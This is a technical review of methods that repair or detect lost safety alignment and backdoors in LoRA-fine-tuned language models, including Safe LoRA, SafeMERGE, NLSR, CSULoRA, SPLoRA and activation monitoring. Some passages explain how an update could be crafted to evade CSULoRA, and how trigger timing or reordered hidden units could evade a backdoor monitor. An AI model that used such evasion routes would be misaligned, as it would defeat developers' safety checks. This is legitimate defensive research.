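Unlike ρ, the plain cosine between ΔW and V has a sign, so it would be worth reporting alongside ρ. Its values would be small because a rank-8 update can match at most eight of V's directions. If V's eight strongest directions hold 5% of its squared length, the cosine can't exceed √0.05 ≈ 0.22. That ceiling is still far above the chance spread for a 4096 × 4096 matrix with independent entries. A clearly negative value would at least show that fine-tuning had pushed that matrix back towards the base model.

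### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, kept V, C and the score but changed the repair. They first train a second adapter on up to 2,500 examples of harmful requests with safe answers. When a layer of the task adapter scores below the threshold, they blend it with the same layer of the safety adapter:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

The best values of α were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, so the flagged layers keep most of the task update. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm benchmark. Safe LoRA lowered this to 15.1% and SafeMERGE to 8.8%, with mathematics accuracy of 77.9% and 78.5% respectively. The original model gave unsafe answers to 11.3%, so SafeMERGE made the model safer on this benchmark than it was before fine-tuning.

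Much of the safety gain comes from the safety adapter. Used alone, it lowered Llama-3.1's rate of unsafe answers to between 6.3% and 8.9%, depending on the number of training examples. Merging more layers made models safer but worse at their tasks, which is a good reason to merge only some layers. This tradeoff doesn't show that the score picks the right layers, but merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would test that.

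The score ignores sign, so it can't identify an update opposed to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues explain the threshold as the point at which an update becomes sufficiently perpendicular or opposed to that direction. Their best thresholds were 0.65 for Qwen-2, 0.7 for Llama-2 and 0.75 for Llama-3.1, and they describe this narrow range as a sign of stability. The range is also close to 0.71, the score of an unrelated update when V is a square matrix of noise. This may be a coincidence, but comparing the scores with a measured chance level would show whether the thresholds separate safe from unsafe updates or only fall in the middle of the chance range. Seth and colleagues calibrated a threshold of 0.95 for their medical fine-tune, so the range doesn't suit every case.

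### Cosine similarity against Euclidean distance

Djuhera and colleagues also tested whether Euclidean distance could select the layers instead. They fine-tuned two models on GSM8K and merged the layers that each measure flagged:

| Model | Selection by | GSM8K accuracy | Unsafe answers on DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No merging | 78.24% | 28.30% |
| | Euclidean distance | 42.10% | 17.40% |
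| | Cosine similarity | 78.50% | 8.80% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | No merging | 70.13% | 25.30% |
| | Euclidean distance | 45.30% | 15.80% |
| | Cosine similarity | 72.90% | 8.20% |

Cosine selection gave better results on both counts in both models. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this to cosine ignoring the size of an update. Fine-tuning can change weights a lot without harming safety, so a distance measure may flag layers that have simply learned the task well. The algebra supports this explanation. Since C usually shrinks an update to almost nothing, the distance between ΔW and CΔW is close to the length of ΔW, so a distance measure mainly flags the layers with the largest updates.

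Losing useful task updates can't fully explain the low scores, because Euclidean selection left both models well below their GSM8K scores before any fine-tuning (73.8% for Llama-3.1 and 58.4% for Qwen-2). The merging must have damaged abilities they already had. The table compares only one Euclidean setting per model. Because raw distance grows with the number of entries, a single cut-off would also flag Llama-3.1's query matrices more readily than its smaller value matrices. The experiment is good evidence against using uncorrected distance in this procedure, but not against measures such as E-DIEM, which standardises the distances before applying a cut-off.

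### NLSR

Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, compare the fine-tuned adapter directly with a safer one. NLSR stands for neuron-level safety realignment. They start with Llama-3-8B and train two adapters on safety data: a weaker one, W₀, by ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and a stronger one, W_a, by training on preferences between answers. They then continue past the stronger adapter in the same direction to obtain a "super-aligned" reference:

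W_e = (1 + β)W_a − βW₀

With β = 0.9, the reference model refused nearly all harmful requests and lost little general ability.

Next, they find the parts of the adapter that contribute most to safe answers. They run the aligned model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, use SVD to keep the directions that best reproduce each layer's outputs, and select the 20% of entries with the largest values, which they call neurons. Each layer's score is the cosine similarity between the selected parts of the reference and of the fine-tuned adapter. Unlike Safe LoRA's score, it can turn negative when fine-tuning reverses the safety update. But they select entries in A and B separately before multiplying the two, so the score depends on how the adapter splits its update between these factors.

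NLSR ranks the layers by similarity instead of applying a fixed threshold, and gives less similar layers a higher probability of repair. Repairing a layer means copying the selected entries from the reference. Yi and colleagues have good reason to use ranks, because the number of layers a fixed threshold flags can vary widely between models aligned with different preference-training methods. A threshold of 0.2 flagged less than a fifth as many layers in a model aligned with ORPO as in one aligned with KTO.

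The NLSR paper tested its method by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 film-review examples, of which between 1% and 30% were harmful. On average, the model then gave harmful answers to 61.1% of the test requests. Safe LoRA reduced this to 53.1% and NLSR to 22.8%, and accuracy on the reviews stayed between 94% and 95% throughout. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 27.2% under Safe LoRA but rose to 55.6% under NLSR.

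Yi and colleagues also ran the kind of control that Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE call for. With 5% harmful data, harmful answers fell from 56.6% to 46.1% when they repaired randomly chosen entries, and to 20.4% when they used their own selection. So choosing the right entries matters, although this tests the choice of entries within layers and not the ranking of the layers. The reference matters too. Without the extrapolation step, the repaired model gave harmful answers to 44.4% of requests after fine-tuning on news articles, compared with 29.9% with it. (The paper's main results give 19.7% for the same task, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.)

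### CSULoRA

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) returns to V but keeps only enough of its dominant directions to hold 95% of its squared length, which avoids the identity problem. It does this on both the output and input sides, giving two subspaces, and splits each update into four blocks: the part inside both subspaces, the two parts inside only one, and the part outside both.

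They keep the first block exactly as it is. They multiply each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where

λ = E_block / (E_inside + 0.05 E_total)

and E is squared length. If 40% of an update's squared length lies inside both subspaces and 20% lies in each of the other blocks, λ is 0.20/0.45 = 0.44, and those blocks keep 69% of their length. No layer has to pass a threshold, because the score sets the amount of shrinkage directly. A final SVD returns the result to the adapter's original rank.

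How much the method shrinks an update still depends on the dimensions of the subspaces. If they cover a tenth of the directions on each side, a random update has only 1% of its squared length inside both and 81% outside both, and the method cuts its length to about a fifth. If they cover 60% on each side, the same update keeps about four-fifths of its length. A harmless update can therefore lose most of its effect in one model and little in another, depending on how evenly alignment training spread its changes.

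To test the method, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 instruction-following examples mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones. They measured utility by the average score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, ASR | Llama-3.2-3B, utility | Gemma-3-4B, ASR | Gemma-3-4B, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
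| Plain LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| Safe LoRA (τ = 0.5) | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

Safe LoRA failed completely on Llama but worked well on Gemma at the same threshold, as we would expect if the chance level of its score differs between models. CSULoRA worked on both. The results come from one random seed, and the ASR is based on matching refusal phrases, so small differences between methods mean little. However, these limitations can't easily explain a fall in ASR from 60.58% to 1.73%.

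CSULoRA also has the sign problem, in a more serious form. An update that exactly reverses V along its 16 strongest directions lies wholly inside both subspaces, so CSULoRA leaves it unchanged, even though it undoes the largest changes that alignment made. The low ASRs suggest that the harmful updates in these experiments mostly worked in other ways, but an attacker who knew the method could design an update to fall within the protected block.

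The four methods differ in both the reference and the job they give to the score:

| Method | Aligned reference | What the score decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | V, with its directions reweighted by C | Whether to replace a layer's update with CΔW |
| SafeMERGE | The same | Whether to blend the layer with a safety adapter |
| NLSR | An adapter extrapolated beyond the aligned one | How likely the layer is to receive entries from the reference |
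| CSULoRA | V's dominant input and output directions | How much to shrink each part of the update |

### What happens when the reference changes

A developer often has several candidate references, and ideally the flags should not depend much on which one they choose. Hsu and colleagues replaced the base model with an aligned model that they had fine-tuned on a few harmful examples, and Safe LoRA's results were almost the same. This is reassuring, but they tested it on an adapter trained purely on harmful data, where the repair removes nearly everything whichever V they use.

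Djuhera and colleagues compared two ways of building the reference for Qwen-2, one from the published base and instruct models and one using a model they had tuned further on 500 safety examples. Safe LoRA replaced mostly the same layers with either reference. The main difference was the scale of the threshold, so a threshold chosen for one reference may be wrong for the other. Their conclusion is unclear because the same passage describes instruct models as sufficiently aligned and an off-the-shelf instruct model as insufficient. If they measured both references from the base model, the overlap in layers is unsurprising, because a small adapter trained on 500 examples would change V very little compared with the full instruction training that V already contains.

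A poorly aligned reference is a bigger worry. Shrinking an update brings the model back towards its aligned starting point, so we can't expect the repair to produce refusals that the starting model never gave. Hsu and colleagues attribute the larger number of replacements in Llama-3 to its weaker alignment. Djuhera and colleagues warn that some instruct models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, are not inherently safety-aligned.

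Safe LoRA did badly as a baseline in *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which mainly used Mistral-7B. GPT-4o judged only 25.1% of its answers safe on AdvBench, 20.7% on HarmBench and 10.0% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of harmful requests. The untreated Mistral-7B base model scored 11.9%, 14.3% and 17.3% on the same tests. Either a weak aligned model or a poorly chosen threshold would explain such low scores, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Reporting the aligned reference's own ASR next to any weight score would make such results much easier to interpret.

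### V contains more than safety

Training that turns a base model into a chat model teaches it to refuse, but also to answer questions, follow a conversation and format its replies. Hsu and colleagues say that V covers both instruction tuning and safety alignment. If refusal accounts for a small part of V, the score mostly compares an update with changes unrelated to safety. Fine-tuning a model to answer with one-word labels might get a low score because it disturbs the conversational style, while a small update that removes refusals might hardly affect the score. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in CSULoRA, whose subspace may be entangled with other things the model learned.

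Subtracting the weights of two models that differ only in their safety training would give a better reference. Hsiung and colleagues trained such a pair on ordinary conversations with and without safety examples. Most of the effect of instruction-following training would cancel, leaving the effect of the safety examples and some random differences between the two runs. Repeating the runs with different seeds would show how large those random differences are. This reference requires training the models, whereas V requires only a download and a subtraction.

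## E-DIEM and the removal of flagged LoRA layers

The crudest way to repair a suspect layer is to delete its adapter, which returns the layer to its aligned weights. In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) delete the adapters of the ten layers that score worst on E-DIEM, a distance measure they adapted from DIEM for LoRA updates. Their method, SPLoRA, left models with a lower attack success rate (ASR) than Safe LoRA did in every comparison they ran. They see this as evidence that E-DIEM finds the right layers, but their equations imply that it ranks layers in the same order as Euclidean distance.

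### How SPLoRA selects layers

SPLoRA runs after fine-tuning and needs no data and no further training:

1. Compute the alignment matrix V for each layer, as Safe LoRA does.
2. Build the exact projector P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Ao and colleagues use a pseudoinverse here, which also works when VᵀV has no inverse.
3. Compute the residual d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖_F, the length of the part of the update that the projector removes.
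4. Convert the residual into an E-DIEM score.
5. Delete the adapter from the ten layers with the highest scores.

An update's projection is its closest approximation within the aligned subspace. Ao and colleagues therefore expect an update that preserves alignment to differ little from its projection. They hypothesise that large residuals are a key cause of lost safety. They also test a variant, SRLoRA, which keeps steps 1 to 4 but replaces each flagged update with PΔW instead of deleting it.

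### Why they changed DIEM

DIEM's baseline is the distance expected between random vectors. Ao and colleagues object that a language model's weights are not random, since architecture and training give them structure that this baseline does not account for. Weights also tend to have long-tailed, sparse distributions, with most values near zero and a few much larger. These larger values can dominate the standard deviation and distort any score that depends on it.

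E-DIEM takes its centre and spread from the adapter itself:

E-DIEM = (s_max − s_min)/IQR × (d − d̄)

Here d̄ is the mean residual over all the adapted layers, and s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances. IQR is the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the residuals. Suppose that an adapter has five layers with residuals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The mean is 4, the range is 9 and the IQR is 2, so the multiplier is 4.5:

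| Residual d | d − d̄ | E-DIEM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −13.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −9 |
| 3 | −1 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 27 |

### The experiments

Ao and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using rank-8 adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention block. In most runs they mixed 1,000 harmless examples (dialogue summaries or Alpaca instructions) with 100 harmful ones. One other run used only Alpaca. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate (ASR) was the share of answers that contained none of 29 refusal phrases. These phrases include "Hello!" and "illegal", so a harmful answer that contains either one counts as a refusal.

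Besides Safe LoRA, the baselines include Vaccine, which makes a model's safety training more resistant to later disturbance. These are the ASRs, in per cent:

| Model and training data | Original | Plain LoRA | Vaccine | Safe LoRA | SRLoRA | SPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, dialogue and harmful | 5.22 | 25.32 | 12.96 | 8.57 | 6.73 | 6.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, dialogue and harmful | 6.15 | 22.52 | 13.56 | 9.37 | 6.23 | 5.73 |
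| Llama-3-8B, dialogue and harmful | 6.62 | 23.52 | 7.42 | 9.40 | 9.07 | 8.85 |
| Gemma-7B, dialogue and harmful | 9.26 | 70.46 | 56.32 | 33.56 | 29.65 | 25.64 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca and harmful | 15.45 | 80.81 | 65.42 | 9.65 | 7.32 | 7.18 |
| Gemma-7B, Alpaca and harmful | 25.64 | 85.32 | 55.38 | 16.42 | 15.43 | 14.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca only | – | 25.23 | 10.32 | 7.43 | 5.85 | 4.61 |

SPLoRA beat Safe LoRA in all seven rows, but Vaccine did better than both on Llama-3-8B, at 7.42% against SPLoRA's 8.85%. SPLoRA removed most of the damage in the Gemma dialogue run, but the ASR was still nearly three times the original model's. Plain LoRA may have damaged Gemma so badly because the learning rate was ten times the one used for Llama-2.

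Removing the flagged layers reduced summary quality only slightly. On the dialogue data, plain LoRA raised Llama-2's word-overlap score (ROUGE-1) from 21.85 to 31.04. The score was 30.86 with SPLoRA and 29.15 with Safe LoRA. Ao and colleagues also tested whether the model's uncertainty helps identify bad summaries, by measuring how accuracy improves as the most uncertain ones are left out. SPLoRA raised this score slightly, from 79.16% to 80.26%. This is useful in a summariser but has no direct connection with refusing harmful requests.

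Some of the reported numbers are either wrong or need an explanation that the paper doesn't give. For Llama-2 trained on Alpaca alone, SPLoRA has an average harmfulness score of 0.79, but an average of ratings from 1 to 5 can't be below 1. This may be a misprint, or the averaging may have counted unrated answers as zero.

The original Llama-2 model also has two different ASRs, 5.22% in the dialogue experiment and 15.45% in the Alpaca experiment, although it wasn't fine-tuned in either. The test conditions must have differed, perhaps in the instructions placed before each request. In the Alpaca experiment, SPLoRA lowered the fine-tuned model's ASR from 80.81% to 7.18% by deleting ten adapter layers. That is odd, because deleting every adapter layer would restore the original model exactly, and the original model's ASR is more than twice as high as SPLoRA's.

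Ao and colleagues present faster answers as another benefit of pruning. The pruned Llama-2 model took 994 seconds to summarise 1,500 dialogues, compared with 1,131 for what they describe as the pre-trained baseline. A pre-trained model has no adapter, so pruning an adapter can't explain why a fine-tuned model runs faster than the baseline, though shorter summaries could. Pruning also saves no time if a developer adds BA into the original weights before using the model, because the adapter then takes no extra time to run.

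### How many layers to delete

To decide how many LoRA layers to delete, Ao and colleagues tried deleting 5, 10, 15 and 20 from the Llama-2 dialogue model. The first and last rows below come from their main results, since deleting no layers leaves plain LoRA and deleting all of them leaves the original model.

| Layers deleted | E-DIEM threshold | ASR | Harmfulness | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
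| None | – | 25.32% | 3.21 | 31.04 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 7.93% | 1.31 | 29.76 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 6.92% | 1.23 | 30.86 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 7.56% | 1.35 | 28.83 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 8.62% | 1.47 | 28.48 |
| All | – | 5.22% | 1.18 | 21.85 |

Removing the first five layers achieves 87% of the fall in ASR that deleting the whole adapter would. If a "layer" is one adapted matrix, as in Safe LoRA, the model has 128 of them, and five is 4%. Either the harm is concentrated in a few matrices that the score identifies, or refusal returns when almost any part of the adapter is removed. The table is consistent with both explanations, which have opposite implications for E-DIEM.

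Past ten layers, the ASR rises again, but the rise is probably too small to interpret. Ao and colleagues don't give the number of harmful requests in their test. If they used 330, as Qi and colleagues did, an ASR near 7% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. From 5 to 10, 15 and 20 layers, the ASR changes by at most 1.1 points at each step.

The thresholds matter more, because lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.88 quadruples the number of deleted layers. A fixed threshold would therefore be hard to reuse across adapters. Ao and colleagues recognise this problem, so they fix the number of layers at ten and use the tenth-highest score as the threshold.

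Ao and colleagues also limit Safe LoRA to ten layers, stating that this matches the method's own procedure. But Hsu and colleagues, who developed Safe LoRA, replaced seven of 64 layers in their Llama-2 dialogue experiment and about 35% of the layers in Llama-3-8B. Ten is about 8% of the layers that Ao and colleagues adapted in Llama-3-8B. Using equal numbers makes the comparison of the two rankings fairer, but the Safe LoRA column doesn't show what the method achieves at the settings its developers chose.

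### Why E-DIEM and raw distance give the same ranking

The algebra and worked examples in the rest of this section are this report's own analysis, based on the published equations. The released code may differ from those equations.

The equations take the mean, the range and the IQR over all the adapted layers of a model. All three are then the same for every layer, and E-DIEM has the form

E-DIEM = c(d − d̄), with c > 0

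E-DIEM subtracts a constant from every residual d and multiplies the result by a positive constant, which doesn't change the order of the layers. The ten layers with the highest E-DIEM scores are therefore the ten with the largest residuals, and Ao and colleagues would have deleted the same layers if they had sorted by d. The paper places s_max and s_min within the interquartile range. If this means they are the two quartiles, then c = 1 and E-DIEM is just d − d̄.

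E-DIEM could change the selection only if its constants varied between layers. For example, a developer might compute one mean and IQR for the query matrices and another for the value matrices. A value update would then score highly if it was large compared with other value updates, even if most query updates were larger.

With pooled constants, the rescaling matters only with a fixed threshold, and then one outlier can change the scores of all the other layers. In the five-layer example, changing the largest residual from 10 to 100 raises the mean from 4 to 22 and the multiplier from 4.5 to 49.5. The score of the layer with a residual of 4 falls from 0 to −891, even though its residual is unchanged. The IQR is robust to outliers, but the mean and the range aren't, so the formula doesn't handle the long tails it was meant to address.

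E-DIEM scores also keep the units of the weights, unlike DIEM scores, because E-DIEM divides by the IQR instead of a variance. Doubling every update in an adapter doubles every E-DIEM score, so a threshold of 0.93 would flag a different set of layers.

### The correction for size disappears

DIEM corrects for the number of entries, n, by subtracting an expected distance that grows with n. E-DIEM uses the same pooled mean for all layers, regardless of their size.

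Suppose the typical entry of ΔW − PΔW is 0.001 in two layers. If one layer has a 4096 × 4096 matrix and the other a 1024 × 4096 matrix, their residuals are 4.096 and 2.048. E-DIEM subtracts the same mean from both, so the larger matrix ranks higher even though the error per entry is the same.

Both sizes occur in Llama-3-8B, where the query and output matrices are 4096 × 4096 and the key and value matrices are 1024 × 4096. If every adapter had the same error per entry, SPLoRA would delete all 64 query and output adapters before any key or value adapter. Llama-3.2-1B has the same imbalance, with 2048 × 2048 and 512 × 2048 matrices. In Llama-2-7B, all four attention matrices are the same size, so experiments on that model can't show whether the measure corrects for size.

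Dividing each residual by √n before comparing layers would restore the correction. It would give both layers in the example a score of 0.001.

### What the residual measures

For an exact projector, the update, its projection and the residual form a right-angled triangle with the update as the longest side. The residual is therefore

d = ‖ΔW‖ sin θ

where θ is the angle between the update and its projection. Safe LoRA's score with the same projector would be cos θ, which leaves out the update's size.

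The two measures can rank the same layers in opposite orders. For example, an update of length 10 with a cosine of 0.99 lies almost entirely inside the aligned subspace but has a residual of 1.41, while an update of length 1 that is perpendicular to the subspace has a residual of 1. SPLoRA would delete the first before the second, and Safe LoRA would do the reverse. The better order depends on which kind of update does more harm, and that can't be determined from the geometry. Neither measure depends on the update's sign.

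A more basic problem is that the exact projector P is the identity matrix when V is square and has full rank, as the earlier analysis of Safe LoRA found. Every residual is then zero except for rounding errors, so the ranking reflects only those errors. The pseudoinverse doesn't help, because the 1024 × 4096 matrices of Llama-3-8B also give an identity projector if their rows are independent. Among the four models, only Gemma-7B avoids this problem, and only in its query, key and value matrices. These have 4,096 outputs and 3,072 inputs, so V can span at most three-quarters of the output directions, and the residual of a random update would be about half its length. Gemma's output matrices have the opposite shape and would still give residuals of zero.

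SRLoRA lowered Llama-2's ASR on the dialogue data from 25.32% to 6.73%. The projector therefore wasn't the identity in practice, because the identity would have left ΔW and the ASR unchanged. As with Safe LoRA, a lower rank or rounding errors could explain why the projector differed from the identity.

Alternatively, the code may use Safe LoRA's approximate matrix C in place of P, in which case replacing an update would have nearly the same effect as deleting it. That would explain why the ASRs of SRLoRA and SPLoRA differ by less than 1.3 points in six of the seven experiments. With C, the residual is also close to ‖ΔW‖, so E-DIEM would rank layers by the size of their updates. The similar results don't prove that the code uses C, since deleting or replacing a layer could restore refusals for other reasons. Anyone who reuses the method should check which matrix the code builds, because SPLoRA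 may amount to deleting the ten largest updates.

### Explaining the gap between E-DIEM and DIEM

Ao and colleagues support their new measure by putting DIEM in its place within SPLoRA. E-DIEM did better on both models they tried:

| Model | ASR, DIEM | ASR, E-DIEM | ROUGE-1, DIEM | ROUGE-1, E-DIEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.03% | 6.92% | 30.32 | 30.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.52% | 5.73% | 29.65 | 31.12 |

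For Llama-2, DIEM and E-DIEM may well rank the layers in the same order. All the matrices have the same n, so DIEM subtracts the same expected distance from each. If its range and variance are also the same for every layer, DIEM orders the layers by raw distance, just as E-DIEM does. Both would then select the same ten layers, and any difference in the results would have to come from chance, such as variation in the generated answers. The gap of 0.11 points is less than one answer in 330.

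DIEM would select different layers if its range came from each layer separately. Writing R for a layer's range, the original formula of Tessari and colleagues simplifies to about

17 × (d/R − √(n/6))

For matrices of equal size, this ranks layers by d/R, the residual relative to the spread of the entries. The comparison would then be between raw and relative distance. That is reasonable to test, but it wouldn't establish Ao and colleagues' conclusion that E-DIEM better captures the structure of a model's weights.

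The matrices in Llama-3.2-1B differ in size, so DIEM's expected distance affects how they rank. Ao and colleagues write this distance as √(2n), the value for random entries with a variance of 1, which gives 2,896 for the 2048 × 2048 matrices and 1,448 for the 512 × 2048 ones. Real residuals are too small to make up the difference of 1,448. A residual that large in one of the larger matrices would require a typical entry of about 0.7, while most trained weights are a few hundredths. If the other constants are shared, the smaller key and value matrices therefore always score higher, and they account for all ten of the highest DIEM scores. E-DIEM tends to favour the larger query and output matrices.

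So the two measures could have selected sets of layers with little or no overlap, yet the ASRs were 6.52% and 5.73%, compared with 22.52% before any deletion. If they did, it probably hardly matters which ten layers the developer deletes. Printing the two lists of layers would show whether they overlap, without any new training.

### Distance against cosine

SRLoRA is more closely comparable to Safe LoRA than SPLoRA is, because SRLoRA and Safe LoRA both replace ten layers with their projections and differ mainly in how they choose the layers. SRLoRA had a lower ASR than Safe LoRA in all seven experiments, by an average of 2.0 percentage points, though the gap on Llama-3-8B was only 0.33 points. The seven results aren't independent, since the experiments reuse models and data, but they are some evidence that choosing layers by distance worked better than choosing them by cosine similarity,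 provided that both methods used the same projection matrix.

Ao and colleagues compared the ten worst layers by each measure and found that E-DIEM's were spread throughout the network's 32 blocks, while Safe LoRA's were mostly near the beginning and end. They suggest that heavy changes to critical layers can harm the model, and that the wider spread better preserves the intended benefits of fine-tuning. This may be true, but a random selection of layers would also be spread throughout the network.

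Djuhera and colleagues found the opposite with SafeMERGE, where selecting layers by Euclidean distance gave more unsafe answers than selecting them by cosine similarity and badly damaged the models' performance in mathematics. The correction E-DIEM makes to raw distance leaves the ranking of layers unchanged, so something else must explain E-DIEM's success.

The number of layers changed is the most likely explanation. Ao and colleagues always changed exactly ten, whereas Djuhera and colleagues applied a threshold, which with cosine flagged 29 layers in Llama-3.1 and 34 in Qwen-2. A distance threshold that flagged far more layers would damage more of the model, even if it ranked them well. The repairs also differ, because SafeMERGE mixes in weights from a second adapter, while SPLoRA adds nothing to the model.

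Differences between the tasks could also explain part of the disagreement. In SPLoRA's main experiments, 100 of the 1,100 training examples were harmful, so large updates may have encoded much of the harm. SafeMERGE's training data were school mathematics problems, so its large updates were more likely to encode the skill the developer wanted. A wrong digit also ruins a mathematics answer, while a less accurate summary can still share most of its words with the reference. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could apply both rankings to the same adapters, change the same number of layers with each, and use the same repair.

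### Repair is not detection

Ao and colleagues state in their abstract that E-DIEM "effectively detects safety misalignment", but their experiments test a repair. They take adapters that they already know are harmful, delete ten layers from each, and measure the ASR again. They do not report the two error rates needed to judge a detector, which are how often it flags a safe model and how often it passes an unsafe one.

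E-DIEM as defined can't be used to judge a whole model, because the scores within any adapter average exactly zero. Harmless and very harmful adapters alike have layers above and below their own mean. If fine-tuning made every residual ten times larger, the same ten layers would still score highest. A rule that always deletes ten layers will also delete ten from a safe adapter. Comparing models would require a mean and IQR from outside the adapter, such as from a set of harmless fine-tunes with the same rank, base model and training recipe.

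The claim that E-DIEM detects harmful layers is more modest, but it also needs a test. One could delete each of Llama-2's 128 adapted matrices in turn, record how much the ASR falls, and correlate the falls with the E-DIEM scores. Deleting matrices one at a time might miss harm that several of them produce together, so the test would be worth repeating with random groups of ten.

Those random groups would also provide a missing control, since Ao and colleagues don't report the effect of deleting ten layers at random, or the ten with the largest ‖ΔW‖. Random selection needs testing because repairing randomly chosen entries achieved part of the benefit of NLSR. If ten random deletions lowered Llama-2's ASR from 25% to about 7%, E-DIEM would have contributed nothing to the repair. If they left it near 20%, the ranking would account for most of the drop, and the largest-norm control would then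 show whether projecting onto V improves on ranking layers by update size alone.

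## Detectors that use the size and spectrum of the update

Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and related methods compare an update with some model of safe behaviour, and have been tested mainly as repairs. Some other methods need no safe-minus-unsafe direction and have been tested on how well they detect or predict a problem, which may be a planted trigger, any behaviour that fine-tuning changed, or a loss of refusals. Good results on one of these problems don't carry over to the others.

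### Monitoring activations along the update's main directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight update to decide what to monitor while the model runs:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in two matrices per layer, the ones that write the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward block.
2. Take the SVD of each ΔW and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer.
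3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Flag a later input if any token's similarity falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

Only the first two steps read the weights. The other two require running the model, and they flag individual inputs instead of scoring the model. The method needs no correction for width because the ranges are measured on the model itself.

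The paper also bounds the false positive rate. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false flag is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because an unusual input often falls outside many ranges at once.

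Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors and on models that had undergone unlearning (training to remove knowledge of a topic). In the unlearning tests, the monitor should flag questions about the removed topic.

| What fine-tuning did | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 66.7–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
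| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three kinds | 56.4–98.6% | 0.97–1.04% |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The monitor's median detection rate was 99.8% over the nine backdoor set-ups and 91.0% over the three unlearned models. It did poorly in some cases, missing over 40% of the attacks in the weakest backdoor set-up and nearly two-thirds of the questions about hazardous knowledge. It also detected some attacks late, flagging only 37.5% of those in the weakest backdoor set-up before the model began its answer.

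The method was more reliable for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, possibly because of rank. If an adapter has a rank of 20 or less, 20 directions cover everything it can write to the layer's output. Altaf found that a full fine-tune can spread its update over more than half of the available directions, so a backdoor may lie outside the 20 strongest. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one weak LoRA result to its trigger words, which were common in the ordinary conversations and so already fell within the recorded ranges. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

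The detection rates are for the first use of a trigger on the monitored model. Each flagged input widens the range, so a second use of the same trigger may go undetected unless the operator excludes flagged inputs when updating the range. Later uses could also go undetected if an attacker used the trigger while the operator was still setting the ranges.

Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with BEAT, which uses only a model's outputs, on the five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning. With false positives limited to 2%, their monitor detected at least 98.7% of attacks on every model, while BEAT detected at most 17%. BEAT did better in its developers' tests, which measured false positives on 100 short prompts instead of a varied mix that included jailbreak attempts.

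A flag means that an input strongly activates something fine-tuning changed, and that change may be an improvement. For example, the monitor flagged 95.4% of the harmful requests given to the model that was fine-tuned to unlearn harmful content. The tests don't include a model that lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. Such a model's activations on harmful requests might be well inside the normal range.

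The same directions can help audit a published model. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations that produced the highest and lowest similarities in three instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many were jailbreak attempts. Requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney were also prominent in OLMo, whose public training data includes such requests. The word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations and 0.5% of Llama's, although both models had processed the same inputs. An audit like this can reveal only behaviour that some input evokes, so it can't find a backdoor if the trigger never appears.

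An attacker could make ΔW meaningless by reordering the model's hidden units, but Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large ΔW would reveal the manipulation. They also tried taking the SVD of the fine-tuned weights directly, without the original model, which gave perfect detection for some models and nearly random results for others.

### Size and spectrum of a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter file contains the update itself, so a developer can compute statistics from it without the original weights and without running the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) and *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) both use such statistics to look for backdoors.

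Lelle measures the size of each update by its dimension-normalised Frobenius norm:

‖BA‖_F / √(d_in × d_out)

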